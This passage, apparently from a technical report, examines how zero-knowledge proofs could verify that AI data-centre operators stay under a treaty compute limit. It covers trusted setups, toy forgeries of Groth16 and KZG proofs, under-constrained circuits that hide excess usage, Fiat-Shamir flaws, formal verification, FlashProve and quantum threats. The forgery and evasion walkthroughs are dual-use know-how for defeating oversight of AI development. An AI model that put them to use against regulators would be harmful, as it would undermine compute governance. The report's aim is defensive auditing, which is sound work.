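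Smaller hidden sites are harder to find. In one satellite study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The table combines their descriptions with the speed of the example's chips.

| Size in H100 equivalents | Visible signs | Time to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large power and cooling systems, hard to conceal | 28 hours |
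| 10,000 | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for the building's size | 12 days |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 116 days |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 3.2 years |

These signs apply when the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If owners deliberately conceal their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents. Any site of that size could exceed the example's limit within a month.

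Smuggling can easily take chips out of official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100 equivalents to China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock. The 90 per cent interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Megaspeed, one company in the study, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA found only about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. Tom's Hardware reports a higher estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which puts restricted NVIDIA hardware in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, or up to about 1.5 million GPUs.

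China could register smuggled chips under a treaty, so they wouldn't necessarily be undeclared. But even the world total is uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in its data on Oracle that had inflated the total by about a million H100 equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten leave about the same number unaccounted for.

Unregistered chips will make up a shrinking share of the stock if factories register all new ones. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continued and nobody retired old chips, today's stock would be about 16 per cent of the total in two years. But a limit fixed in FLOP doesn't rise with the stock, and a million unregistered H100 equivalents running at full speed could do $10^{25}$ FLOP in under three hours.

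## Who generates the parameters of the proof system

Some proof systems work only with public parameters that someone computes from secret random numbers, a step called a trusted setup. Anyone who keeps those numbers can prove false statements, so an operator that had them could prove any compute total, even if every counter was accurate and the registry was complete. Groth16 and Plonk, two popular systems with very short proofs, have this weakness. Bulletproofs, Ligero and STARKs (another family of proofs built on hashing) don't, because their parameters are generated without secrets.

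### Forging a Groth16 proof

Groth, in *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments*, describes a proof that consists of three points. The regulator uses pairings to check one equation between the points' hidden multipliers:

$$AB = \alpha\beta + V\gamma + C\delta.$$

$A$, $B$ and $C$ come from the proof, and $V$ depends on public inputs such as the limit and the reporting period. The setup secrets are $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$, $\delta$ and a fifth number, at which the setup evaluates the circuit's polynomials. The secrets appear in the published parameters only as hidden multipliers of points, as in $\alpha G$. An honest operator makes its proof by combining these points with its readings.

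Someone who kept the secrets doesn't need any readings. They can pick $A$ and $B$ at random and compute

$$C = \frac{AB - \alpha\beta - V\gamma}{\delta}.$$

Suppose $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 3$, $\gamma = 4$, $\delta = 5$ and $V = 1$, with all arithmetic modulo 17. A forger who picks $A = 7$ and $B = 9$ gets $C = (12 - 6 - 4)/5 = 14$, and the equation holds.

Groth uses this same method of forging proofs to show that the system is zero-knowledge, because forged proofs have exactly the same distribution as real ones. For the same reason, nobody could later recognise a forged proof by examining it.

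The parameters encode the circuit's equations, so each circuit needs its own setup. A regulator could change the limit or the dates without a new setup, because those are public inputs. Changing the report format or fixing a bug would require another setup.

### One setup for many circuits

Plonk avoids this repetition by using KZG commitments, named after Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg. The setup has a single secret $\tau$, and the parameters are the points

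$$G,\ \tau G,\ \tau^2 G,\ \dots,\ \tau^d G \quad\text{and}\quad P_2,\ \tau P_2,$$

where $P_2$ is a fixed point in the pairing's second group. The operator commits to a polynomial $f$ by combining these points into $F = f(\tau)G$. To prove that $f(z) = y$, it divides $f(X) - y$ by $X - z$, which leaves no remainder only if the claim is true. It sends $W = q(\tau)G$, where $q$ is the quotient, and the regulator checks that

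$$h(F - yG,\ P_2) = h(W,\ \tau P_2 - zP_2).$$

Someone who knows $\tau$ can skip the division and compute $W = \frac{1}{\tau - z}(F - yG)$ for any $y$, even an incorrect one. Plonk checks the whole circuit through such claims about polynomials, so anyone who knows $\tau$ can produce a proof that the verifier will accept for any statement, even a false one.

In *PlonK* (Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru, 2025), the same parameters work for every circuit up to a fixed size. A new party can update them at any time by adding its own secret.

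### Multiplying secrets together

Several parties can generate the parameters in a ceremony, so that none of them learns the final secret. For KZG, the first party picks $\tau_1$ and publishes $\tau_1G$, $\tau_1^2G$ and so on. The second picks $\tau_2$ and multiplies the first point by $\tau_2$, the next by $\tau_2^2$, and so on up the list. A third party does the same with $\tau_3$, which makes the final secret

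$$\tau = \tau_1\tau_2\tau_3.$$

Suppose the first two parties collude and know that $\tau_1\tau_2 = 15$ modulo 17. As $\tau_3$ runs from 1 to 16, $15\tau_3$ modulo 17 takes each value from 1 to 16 exactly once. If the third party chose $\tau_3$ at random and destroyed it, the other two know no more about $\tau$ than anyone else who has the final points, so one honest participant is enough.

A dishonest party could try to throw away everyone else's work and publish powers of a number it chose alone. To prevent this, each party publishes $\tau_iP_2$ and proves that it knows $\tau_i$. Anyone can then check that it really multiplied the previous point:

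$$h(\text{new } \tau G,\ P_2) = h(\text{old } \tau G,\ \tau_iP_2).$$

Similar checks confirm that the remaining points are successive powers of one nonzero number.

Groth16 needs a second phase for each circuit, in which the parties multiply their secrets into $\delta$. Pruden and Matlala (2021) explain that contributors to the first phase can take turns and don't have to be selected in advance. The original protocol ended with a contribution from a public source of randomness, to stop the last participant from biasing the result. Researchers later proved this step unnecessary, according to the cryptography blog alinush.

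### Regulators, operators and rival states

With one regulator and one operator, only the regulator has to worry about forged proofs. If the regulator contributes a random secret and then destroys it, the operator can't forge proofs. The regulator could also generate the parameters alone, as long as nobody stole its secret. Two rival states would each contribute a secret, because each has to check the other's proofs. Neither would have to trust the other or a neutral body to generate the parameters.

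Frigo and shelat rejected trusted setups for identity documents, calling a ceremony among all the issuers "highly impractical and unlikely". Every American state issues driving licences, and huge numbers of websites might check them. A treaty on AI compute, by contrast, might have only a few parties, and they would already be meeting to agree on inspections and a registry. The objection is therefore much weaker here, although Groth16 would require the parties to meet again whenever the circuit changed.

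The risk of a dishonest setup matters more when people who took no part in the ceremony rely on the proof. Suppose two allied states run the ceremony, and a third later reads their proofs. If both allies kept their secrets and shared them, either could forge a proof that the third state would accept. A court or the public would be in the same position. With Plonk, the third state could add its own secret when it joined the treaty and trust every proof made with the updated parameters. It still could not trust earlier proofs, so the allies would have to redo them if it wanted to check past months. With Groth16, the parties would have to run both phases of the ceremony again.

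### Ceremonies so far

The practical experience comes from cryptocurrency. The first major ceremony, for Zcash in 2016, had only six participants because it required many rounds of communication, according to Vitalik Buterin's *How do trusted setups work?* (2022). About 200 people took part in Zcash's 2018 ceremony, which used the newer protocol.

Ethereum's ceremony for KZG parameters was far larger, with 141,416 contributions over 208 days in 2023 (Ethereum Foundation, 2024). Many came from linked accounts under one person's control, so there were fewer independent participants than contributions. This didn't make the parameters less secure, because extra contributions from a dishonest person can't cancel an honest one.

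NCC Group's *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation* notes that each additional contributor makes it more likely that at least one is honest. If each of six participants independently had a one-in-ten chance of keeping its secret instead of destroying it, the chance that all six kept theirs would be one in a million. But the chances aren't independent if everyone runs the same faulty software. Ethereum's participants could choose among several independently written programs. Some contributors also used computers with no network connection, or destroyed the hardware afterwards. A state could take the same precautions with a machine it used only once.

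No public evidence shows that anyone has kept the secrets from these ceremonies and forged proofs, but forged proofs would look like real ones. Zcash's counterfeiting flaw came instead from an error in the published construction. The known failures in live systems happened because developers skipped the second phase of the Groth16 setup, which let attackers and friendly hackers forge proofs against two cryptocurrency services, Veil and Foom, in early 2026.

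zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains the error. The setup software initially gives $\gamma$ and $\delta$ the same value and relies on the second phase to change $\delta$. If nobody contributes, the equation becomes

$$AB = \alpha\beta + (V + C)\gamma.$$

Anyone can then copy the published points for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ into the proof and choose $C = -V$. The equation holds for any public inputs, and the forger needs no secrets.

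An attacker took Veil's entire balance of 2.9 ether, the Ethereum currency, in 29 withdrawals. Friendly hackers took nearly all the tokens at Foom before a thief could. zkSecurity values those tokens at about $1.4 million, while Rekt News' *DEFAULT SETTINGS* (2026) reports a loss of $2.26 million.

Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues warn that even small errors in a Groth16 setup could break it completely. A regulator should therefore take part in the ceremony and also recheck the whole transcript, confirm that the final parameters match the agreed circuit, and check that $\gamma$ and $\delta$ differ. RISC Zero's *Trusted Setup Security* tells outsiders how to check that company's ceremony, partly so that they can detect someone passing off a different circuit as the real one.

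### Parameters that could expose the readings

The operator, by contrast, fears that the regulator could design the parameters to reveal the operator's readings. Merely keeping the setup secrets doesn't help the regulator do this, because under Groth's definition of zero-knowledge, the proof reveals nothing even to an attacker who has them. But the definition applies only if whoever made the parameters followed the correct procedure.

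A regulator that generated the parameters alone might be able to learn about the operator's readings from the proof. In Groth16, the operator masks the first point of its proof by adding a random multiple of $\delta G$. If the regulator published the zero point in place of $\delta G$, the mask would disappear. The regulator could then test guesses about the readings, as it could with a digest that had no blinding factor.

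Subversion-resistant zero knowledge means that proofs stay private even if an adversary chose the parameters. The operator gets this protection by checking the parameters before first using them. It uses pairings to confirm that the points in the parameters are nonzero, are consistent with one another and encode the agreed circuit. If the parameters are well formed, the proof's points $A$ and $B$ are completely random and the verification equation determines $C$, so the proof reveals only that the statement is true. Georg Fuchsbauer proved in 2018, under an additional assumption, that Groth16 has this property.

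The operator therefore doesn't need to contribute to the ceremony to protect its readings. The regulator can't run an equivalent check to rule out forgery, because correct parameters look the same whether or not someone kept the secrets.

### The second point in a Pedersen commitment

Pedersen commitments need no ceremony, but they have a secret that nobody should know. If $H = tG$ and the operator knows $t$, it can open a commitment to $v$ as any other value $v'$ by using the blinding factor

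$$r' = r + \frac{v - v'}{t}.$$

Modulo 17, let $t = 3$, $v = 12$ and $r = 5$, so that the commitment has the multiplier $12 + 3 \cdot 5 = 10$. The operator can open it as 8 with $r' = 12$, because $8 + 3 \cdot 12$ is also 10. In the worked example, the operator could open the fleet's summed commitment to $1.2 \times 10^{13}$ units as $8 \times 10^{12}$, then make a valid range proof. The chips' signatures wouldn't prevent this, because the commitments themselves would be unchanged.

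The parties can avoid the problem by deriving $H$ from a public text, such as the treaty's title. They hash the text together with a counter and use the result as an $x$-coordinate. If no point on the curve has that coordinate, they increase the counter and try again. About half the attempts succeed.

For example, on the small curve $y^2 = x^3 + 2x + 2$ modulo 17, the first hash might give $x = 1$. The right-hand side is then 5, which isn't a square modulo 17. If the next hash gives $x = 3$, the right-hand side is 1, so $H$ can be $(3, 1)$. On a curve this small, anyone can find that $H = 4G$ when $G = (5, 1)$. On P-384, finding the multiplier would mean solving a discrete logarithm, and trying many different texts wouldn't help.

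Hashing the text to a number $t$ and setting $H = tG$ would be a serious mistake, because everyone could then compute $t$. The parties must also check which $H$ the accelerators use. If a manufacturer's firmware replaced $H$ with a known multiple of $G$, an operator that chose its own blinding factors could have the chip sign a commitment and then open it to a false reading.

Bulletproofs can use the same method for their other public points. A single proof for the example's 10,000 differences would need about a million points, and the regulator can rederive all of them itself.

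### The cost of avoiding secrets

The work needed to prove compliance depends on how the chips report their usage. If they sign Pedersen commitments and the regulator trusts their counters, one 672-byte Bulletproof is enough to complete the proof. In that case, a trusted setup would offer almost no benefit.

The difference is larger if the chips sign hashes of their readings, because the operator has to prove 20,000 short hashes. The table's figures are based on 100 batches for Groth16 and Plonk and 625 batches of 32 hashes for Frigo and shelat's Ligero-based system. They exclude the work of combining the batches into one total.

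| System | Setup | Total proof size | Time to check | Time to make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | Secret, for each circuit | 19 KB | 0.4 s | about 13 hours, one core |
| Plonk | Secret, for many circuits | 53 KB | under 1 s | about 9 hours, four-core laptop |
| Frigo and shelat | No secrets | 125 MB | under 6 minutes | 3 minutes, one thread |

These are rough extrapolations from different machines. The Groth16 row uses circom-ECDSA's speed, and faster provers exist. The Plonk row assumes three gates per constraint and scales up a test in which Gabizon and colleagues proved circuits of over a million gates in under 23 seconds. The last row uses Frigo and shelat's proof size of about 200 kilobytes for short runs of hashes.

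STARKs lie somewhere in between. Frigo and shelat say that STARK proofs are smaller than Ligero's but take longer to make. They tested one STARK program, which needed 106 seconds on one core for a single block of SHA-256. That was only one program, and they had designed a competing system.

Some developers convert a STARK into a Groth16 proof to shorten it. RISC Zero does this for blockchains, where memory is limited, but the shorter proof depends on a trusted setup, which the STARK does not need. A regulator with an ordinary computer can check the original STARK instead.

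Avoiding a ceremony is well worth 125 megabytes and a few minutes of checking for each monthly report. Short proofs would be more useful to outsiders storing and checking years of reports from many operators, but outsiders who took no part in the ceremony have the least reason to trust its parameters.

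## How a faulty circuit could pass a false total

Honestly generated parameters and a sound proof system guarantee only that the operator's secret values satisfy the circuit's equations. If those equations omit a condition implicit in the law, an operator can satisfy them with a false total. Such a circuit is under-constrained, meaning that it accepts at least one witness (a complete set of secret values) that the intended statement would rule out. The operator can exploit this without breaking any cryptography by finding values that the designer didn't foresee, and the zero-knowledge property then hides those values from the regulator.

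### Negative usage with genuine signatures

Suppose the example fleet has done $1.2 \times 10^{13}$ units of work, or $1.2 \times 10^9$ per chip, against a limit of $10^{13}$. The circuit checks every signature and includes a range proof for the slack. But the designer assumed that a cumulative counter can only rise, and left out the bounds on each chip's usage.

In 400 of the chips, the counter stood at $5 \times 10^9$ at the start of the month. Just after signing that reading, these chips lost their count, perhaps because the operator cut the power in a way the manufacturer hadn't planned for. They restarted from zero, did as much work as the others and signed an end reading of $1.2 \times 10^9$. The circuit therefore computes each one's usage as

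$$E_i - S_i = 1.2 \times 10^9 - 5 \times 10^9 = -3.8 \times 10^9,$$

and the fleet's total as

$$9{,}600 \times 1.2 \times 10^9 - 400 \times 3.8 \times 10^9 = 10^{13}.$$

The slack is exactly zero, so the proof passes. All 20,000 signatures are genuine, and the registry and the setup are in order.

A 32-bit range proof on each difference stops this fraud, because negative differences wrap around to numbers far too large for 32 bits. But it catches only resets that leave the end reading below the start reading. If the counters of newer chips restarted from $10^9$ and ended at $1.2 \times 10^9$, each chip would show a plausible usage of $2 \times 10^8$, and two thousand such chips would hide the whole excess.

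A signed count of resets, the remedy described earlier for on-chip commitments, closes this gap. Let $c_i$ and $c_i'$ be the counts at the start and end of the month. The circuit adds a secret bit $b_i$ for each chip, like the one for silent chips, with the constraints

$$b_i(b_i - 1) = 0, \qquad b_i(c_i' - c_i) = 0, \qquad u_i = b_i(E_i - S_i) + (1 - b_i)M.$$

If the counts differ, $b_i$ must be 0 and the circuit counts the chip at its maximum, $M$. The 400 chips then add about $1.04 \times 10^{12}$ units instead of subtracting $1.52 \times 10^{12}$, and the total of $1.256 \times 10^{13}$ fails. A hash-chained log would also expose the reset.

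### Wrapped numbers, double forms and misread bytes

Small fields make wraparound easier to trigger. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving a language model's output that works modulo the prime 2,130,706,433. If a usage circuit stored each chip's usage as one number in that field, a chip that had done $2.4 \times 10^9$ units would appear to have done 269,293,567. This small positive number would pass a range check. With 939 such chips, the operator could hide the example's excess.

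Solberg pairs every equation with bounds that keep both sides below the prime. His system rejected a forged proof that relied on a number wrapping around the prime, but it accepted the same proof after he removed one range bound from the prover and the verifier.

Lookups can also wrap around. The lookup check described earlier adds one fraction for every digit, and a digit outside the table normally leaves an unmatched fraction. But if the same false digit appears exactly $p$ times, its fractions add up to zero modulo $p$ and the check misses it. Solberg's largest proofs need more lookups than the value of his prime, so he splits them into chunks of at most $2^{30}$ lookups. The example fleet's range checks need only about 20,000.

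Ordinary software can contain the same mistake. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) proves that a program ran correctly, so a designer can write a program instead of a circuit. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) includes a toy program that adds two hidden 32-bit numbers. Its output of 5 could come from 2 and 3, or from 6 and 4,294,967,295. If a usage program kept the fleet's total in 32 bits, every fleet would pass with a valid proof, because no 32-bit number is as large as $10^{13}$.

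Another fault arises when a number has two binary forms. Suppose a circuit packs a chip's hour number and reading into one field element, with the reading in the lowest three bits. Modulo 17, the element 7 is 00111 in five bits. The bits 11000 represent 24, which also equals 7 modulo 17, but their lowest three bits are 000. The operator can turn a reading of 7 into 0 unless the circuit checks the leading bits. Four bits would be safe, because no two four-bit numbers differ by 17. The same problem arises when a circuit splits elements of a 254-bit field into 254 bits without checking that the result is below the prime.

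A circuit can also read the counter from the wrong place in a signed report. Suppose the chip writes its reading as eight bytes, lowest first, and the circuit lets the operator specify where they begin. If the operator specifies a position one byte too late and the byte after the reading is zero, the circuit misses the lowest byte, which in effect divides the reading by 256. A start reading of $5 \times 10^9$ becomes 19,531,250, and an end reading of $6.2 \times 10^9$ becomes 24,218,750. The chip's usage appears to be 4,687,500 instead of $1.2 \times 10^9$. Doing this to 1,674 chips would bring the total under the limit, and neither the range proof nor the reset count would reveal it. The circuit must fix the position or check the block number and length that precede the reading.

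### Flaws in published and deployed systems

*What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) analyses 141 vulnerabilities in implementations of SNARKs, the family of short proofs that includes Groth16 and Plonk. It disputes the common view that such proofs are "just math" and therefore safe in practice. The count is large enough that a regulator should expect faults in a new system, but it isn't a failure rate, because it covers only flaws that people found and reported.

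Experts can also miss errors in the mathematics itself. In March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, then at the company behind the cryptocurrency Zcash, found a mistake in the 2014 paper on which Zcash's first proof system was based. The setup procedure published extra points that honest provers never used. A cheat could use them to turn a proof of one statement into a valid proof of another, and so create coins from nothing. The company kept the flaw secret, replaced the proof system in October 2018 and announced the discovery in February 2019. It had found no evidence of counterfeiting.

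A forged Zcash proof would have looked like any other. But the amounts entering and leaving the hidden pool were public, so anyone could have seen if more coins had come out than had gone in. The thefts from Veil and Foom were visible because money disappeared. An operator that forged a compute total would steal nothing, so no victim would report it. The nearest equivalent to Zcash's public tally would be an independent record such as the data centre's power use.

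### Challenges that leave something out

Most systems derive the regulator's random challenges by hashing, a technique known as the Fiat-Shamir transformation. It is safe only if the hash covers everything the operator might otherwise choose afterwards. Suppose the operator has to prove that a commitment $Y$ contains zero, using Schnorr's protocol, but the software computes the challenge as $e = \mathrm{Hash}(A)$ and leaves out $Y$. The operator can set $A = G$, pick any $z$, compute $e$ and only then choose

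$$Y = \frac{1}{e}(zH - G).$$

The regulator's check, $zH = A + eY$, holds. Modulo 17, with $A = G$, $e = 5$ and $z = 3$, this gives $Y = 10G + 4H$. This $Y$ is a commitment to 10, but the regulator accepts the operator's proof that it is a commitment to zero. Including $Y$ in the hash prevents this, because any change to $Y$ then changes $e$. Commitments signed by the chips are less vulnerable, since the operator can't choose them after seeing the challenge $e$.

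Quang Dao, Jim Miller and colleagues examined more than 75 open-source implementations in 2023 and found mistakes of this type in 36. In 2025, developers of the Solana blockchain fixed two in the program that checks proofs about hidden token balances. An attacker could have created unlimited tokens. The developers knew of no exploitation, but because the balances were hidden, counterfeit tokens would have been hard to recognise until someone withdrew them.

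Even software that hashes everything can be vulnerable if a cheating operator designs the circuit. In January 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed how to attack a standard sumcheck-based protocol whatever hash function it uses. They built a circuit that computes the hash and so can compute its own challenge in advance. For any ordinary circuit, they could build another that gives the same results but lets them prove a false output. The forged proof passes every check, so only someone who read the circuit could notice the trap. The regulator should write the circuit or review it line by line, and never accept one supplied by the operator.

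For hash-based proofs, it is also uncertain how many checks are needed. Systems such as Ligero and STARKs check encoded data at a random sample of positions, and the number required depends on how easily a bad encoding can pass for a good one. With a code that doubles the length of the data, the best established proofs give about half a bit of security per position, while a widely used conjecture would give nearly one bit. Reaching 100 bits would therefore take about 200 positions under the proven bound, or about 100 under the conjecture.

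In November 2025 several teams published counterexamples to the strongest form of this conjecture. None included a practical forgery against a deployed system, but they removed the justification for the most aggressive settings. If someone exploited the gap, the failed attempts would happen on the operator's own computers, and the regulator would see only an ordinary proof. Solberg uses proven bounds and puts the chance of a false proof at about $2^{-103}$. Thirty of those 103 bits come from requiring extra hashing for each attempt. A monthly usage report could easily include the additional positions that proven bounds require.

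Rechecking later offers some protection against all of these flaws, as it does against keys revoked late. Once someone has repaired a flaw, the regulator can demand new proofs for past months, and an operator that had used the flaw to cheat could not produce valid ones.

### Detectors, second verifiers and spot checks

Automated detectors look for circuits in which the same inputs allow two different results. In 2023 Shankara Pailoor and colleagues tested one such tool, QED², on 163 circuits. It determined whether about 70 per cent of them had this flaw, and it found eight previously unreported faults. QED² could detect the double binary form, because one element can be read in two ways. It would miss a misread byte if the circuit treated the byte's position as an ordinary input.

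A detector of this kind would also miss the fault in the central example, because subtracting $5 \times 10^9$ from $1.2 \times 10^9$ has only one answer, even though that answer makes no sense as usage. But it might flag the repaired circuit, because the bit $b_i$ lets the operator choose a higher charge. Somebody still has to decide which results the law should allow.

Two independently written verifiers can expose a programming error, because they will disagree about some proof, but they won't expose an error in a circuit that both use. The regulator could instead commission two circuits from separate teams and require a proof for each. For in-circuit verification, this would roughly double the example operator's estimated 23 to 79 minutes of work, which is still acceptable for a monthly report. Both teams could still overlook the same reset, so each should also write forgeries that the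 other's circuit should reject. Solberg's tests include many such forgeries, along with proofs in which he corrupted each message in turn.

Spot checks don't use a proof system. After the operator has committed to its readings, the regulator picks chips at random and asks to see their signed reports. In the central example, checking the reports of 113 chips would give a 99 per cent chance of including one of the 400, and that chip's report would show an end reading lower than its start reading. Anyone who read the report with ordinary software would also notice a misread byte.

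A forged sum is harder to catch because every individual reading could be correct, but the sample's average could still expose it. A fleet at the limit averages $10^9$ units per chip, while this one averages $1.2 \times 10^9$. If usage typically varied from chip to chip by half the average, 113 readings would usually be enough to distinguish the two. They would also show the fleet's total to within about 10 per cent, so frequent large samples would reveal much of what the proof is meant to hide.

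A strange reading could also come from an accidental fault. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an arms agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical bug as a deliberate violation. It recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what false alarms look like, and agreeing on a series of steps that disclose progressively more until the cause is found to be error or malice. For a reset, the steps might be opening the chip's older readings, then opening its log, and finally inspecting the chip.

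### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a mathematical argument with a small core program. Readers don't have to follow the argument, but they still have to judge whether the theorem means what they think it means. For a usage proof, a Lean theorem could correctly state that any accepted report has $\sum_i (E_i - S_i) \le L$, with ordinary subtraction. The faulty circuit in the central example satisfies that theorem. Lean would expose the missing condition only if the theorem were about the work the chips actually did and described how counters can reset.

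Researchers now use Lean on several parts of a proof system. Succinct, the company behind the zkVM SP1, announced a compiler that adds zero knowledge to hash-based proofs for about 3 per cent more work by the prover. Flock and BinarySpartan would need this kind of masking. The compiler rests on thirty pages of arguments that had not yet been peer reviewed. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes using an AI model to formalise the main theorems. Dalal found strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions but doesn't consider this a substitute for thorough review.

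*SP1 Lean* addresses under-constrained circuits. SP1 represents each instruction, such as an addition or comparison, as rows of constraints, and the project proves that any row satisfying the constraints SP1 actually enforces contains the right result. A regulator could then write the usage rule as a short program with more confidence in the circuit beneath it. The program would still need review, because a verified machine would also run a flawed program, such as one that kept its total in 32 bits.

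The software that makes and checks proofs can fail too. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* warns that a bug in one round of FRI, the test many hash-based proof systems use for encoded data, silently corrupts every proof a zkVM produces. Its pipeline translates Rust code into Lean for verification, but the translation tools handle only some code, and some of the work is still manual.

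According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, Google DeepMind proved that the machine code of the encryption library in the messaging app Signal matches its specification. AI agents wrote most of the proof, including 5.3 million lines of Lean about the machine code, and flagged 1 per cent of the codebase for people to review. The same method could in principle confirm that a regulator's verifier matches its specification, although nobody appears to have tried this.

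### FlashProve

The most prominent recent use of these methods on an AI proof system is FlashProve, which Anthropic released on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. FlashProve proves that a particular language model produced a particular reply, without revealing the model's weights. It doesn't count operations, so it couldn't replace a usage proof. But Anthropic said in its announcement that such proofs could help in "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", meaning rules on how fast companies develop AI (quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities*, 2026).

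The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. It then proves that an integer version of the model, which uses tables in place of functions that are awkward to prove, gives the claimed output. Like Ligero, the system relies on hashing and Reed-Solomon codes. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses roughly 17 billion of its about 400 billion parameters for each token.

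| Item | Figure reported for FlashProve |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, enough for some 16 million requests |
| Making proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 with 24 processor cores |
| Memory | One 80 GB GPU and about 290 GB on the host |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with normal processing | About 72 times across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

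An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds, though the two tests may have used different hardware.

Under FlashProve's default policy, a proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after the given text, according to Solberg, whose Sable is a competing system. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply but allows some departures from the top choice. Neither policy checks random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short passes as a shorter reply. FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models and handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time. It doesn't hide the model's architecture, and Anthropic has warned that the time taken to make a proof could leak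 information about the weights, according to Infobae.

The integer model also differs from the one providers normally run. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the integer model's top choice at every position. Solberg cites disagreement at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions on two sets of text. If disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching throughout, even at the lower rate. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, claims to prove replies from unmodified floating-point software instead, with 28 Lean modules and no unfinished proofs.

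Anthropic's team used Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol accepts honest proofs, rejects false ones except with negligible probability, and keeps the weights hidden. They also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The Lean verifier is slow, so users would normally run a separate one written in C++. The two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof, but the C++ program has no formal guarantee.

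Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code describe the same system. Someone has to read the Lean statements to compare them, and the team supplies a visualiser to help. The prover isn't formally verified either. A fault there couldn't make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak the secrets the proof should hide. The software is an unmaintained research release, according to Ticong, and Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

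Part of this gap would be easier to close for compute usage. FlashProve needs a fast verifier because a customer might check every reply. A regulator would receive only one report a month from each operator, so it could probably check every report with the slow, verified program instead of the fast one.

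## How long the commitments and proofs stay secure against quantum computers

Someone may dispute a compliance record years after the regulator accepted it, and an accelerator normally keeps its signing key for life. By then, a large quantum computer may be able to find discrete logarithms quickly using Shor's algorithm. ECDSA, Pedersen commitments, Bulletproofs, BBS and pairing-based proofs all rely on those logarithms being hard to find. If that happens, some of these schemes would let an operator change what it had claimed, and others would let a regulator read what the operator had hidden.

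### Pedersen and ElGamal commitments

A Pedersen commitment, $C = vG + rH$, would stop being binding, because Shor's algorithm would find the number $t$ for which $H = tG$, and an operator who knew $t$ could open any commitment as any value. Every chip uses the same $G$ and $H$, so finding $t$ once would break the binding of the whole fleet's commitments for every month on record. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "on-setup" attack, in which a quantum computer runs once to create a backdoor that works on an ordinary computer from then on. Its examples include creating new coins in Mimblewimble, a cryptocurrency design that hides amounts in Pedersen commitments.

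The hidden values stay secret, because a Pedersen commitment hides them even from someone with unlimited computing power.

An ElGamal commitment reverses this. It consists of two points,

$$C_1 = rG, \qquad C_2 = vG + rH.$$

The first point fixes $r$, and the second then fixes $v$, so no computer can open the pair as another value. But anyone who knows $t$ can calculate $C_2 - tC_1 = vG$ and find $v$ by trying the possible readings. In the earlier example modulo 17, where $t = 3$, $v = 12$ and $r = 5$, the operator could reopen the Pedersen commitment as 8 by using $r = 12$. The ElGamal commitment to the same value is the pair $(5, 10)$, whose first number rules out $r = 12$. But anyone who knows $t$ can recover $v$ by calculating $10 - 3 \times 5 = -5$, which is 12 modulo 17.

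No commitment can be unconditionally both hiding and binding. If it hides the value perfectly, openings to other values must exist, and a powerful enough computer can find them. For compute usage, Pedersen commitments are usually the better choice because the regulator can guard against later changes by keeping dated records, whereas an operator can't stop a rival state from using a future quantum computer to read ElGamal commitments it has already copied.

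No known quantum attack breaks salted hashes, though they are not unconditionally secure in either respect. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs about $\sqrt{N}$ steps to search $N$ possibilities, so guessing a 256-bit blinding factor would take about $2^{128}$ steps.

### Soundness and secrecy of the proofs

Bulletproofs have the same strengths and weaknesses against quantum computers as the Pedersen commitments inside them. An operator who knew how the public points were related could change the committed bits after seeing the challenges, and so falsely prove that a negative slack was in range. Old proofs would still reveal nothing, as long as the software chose its masks truly at random.

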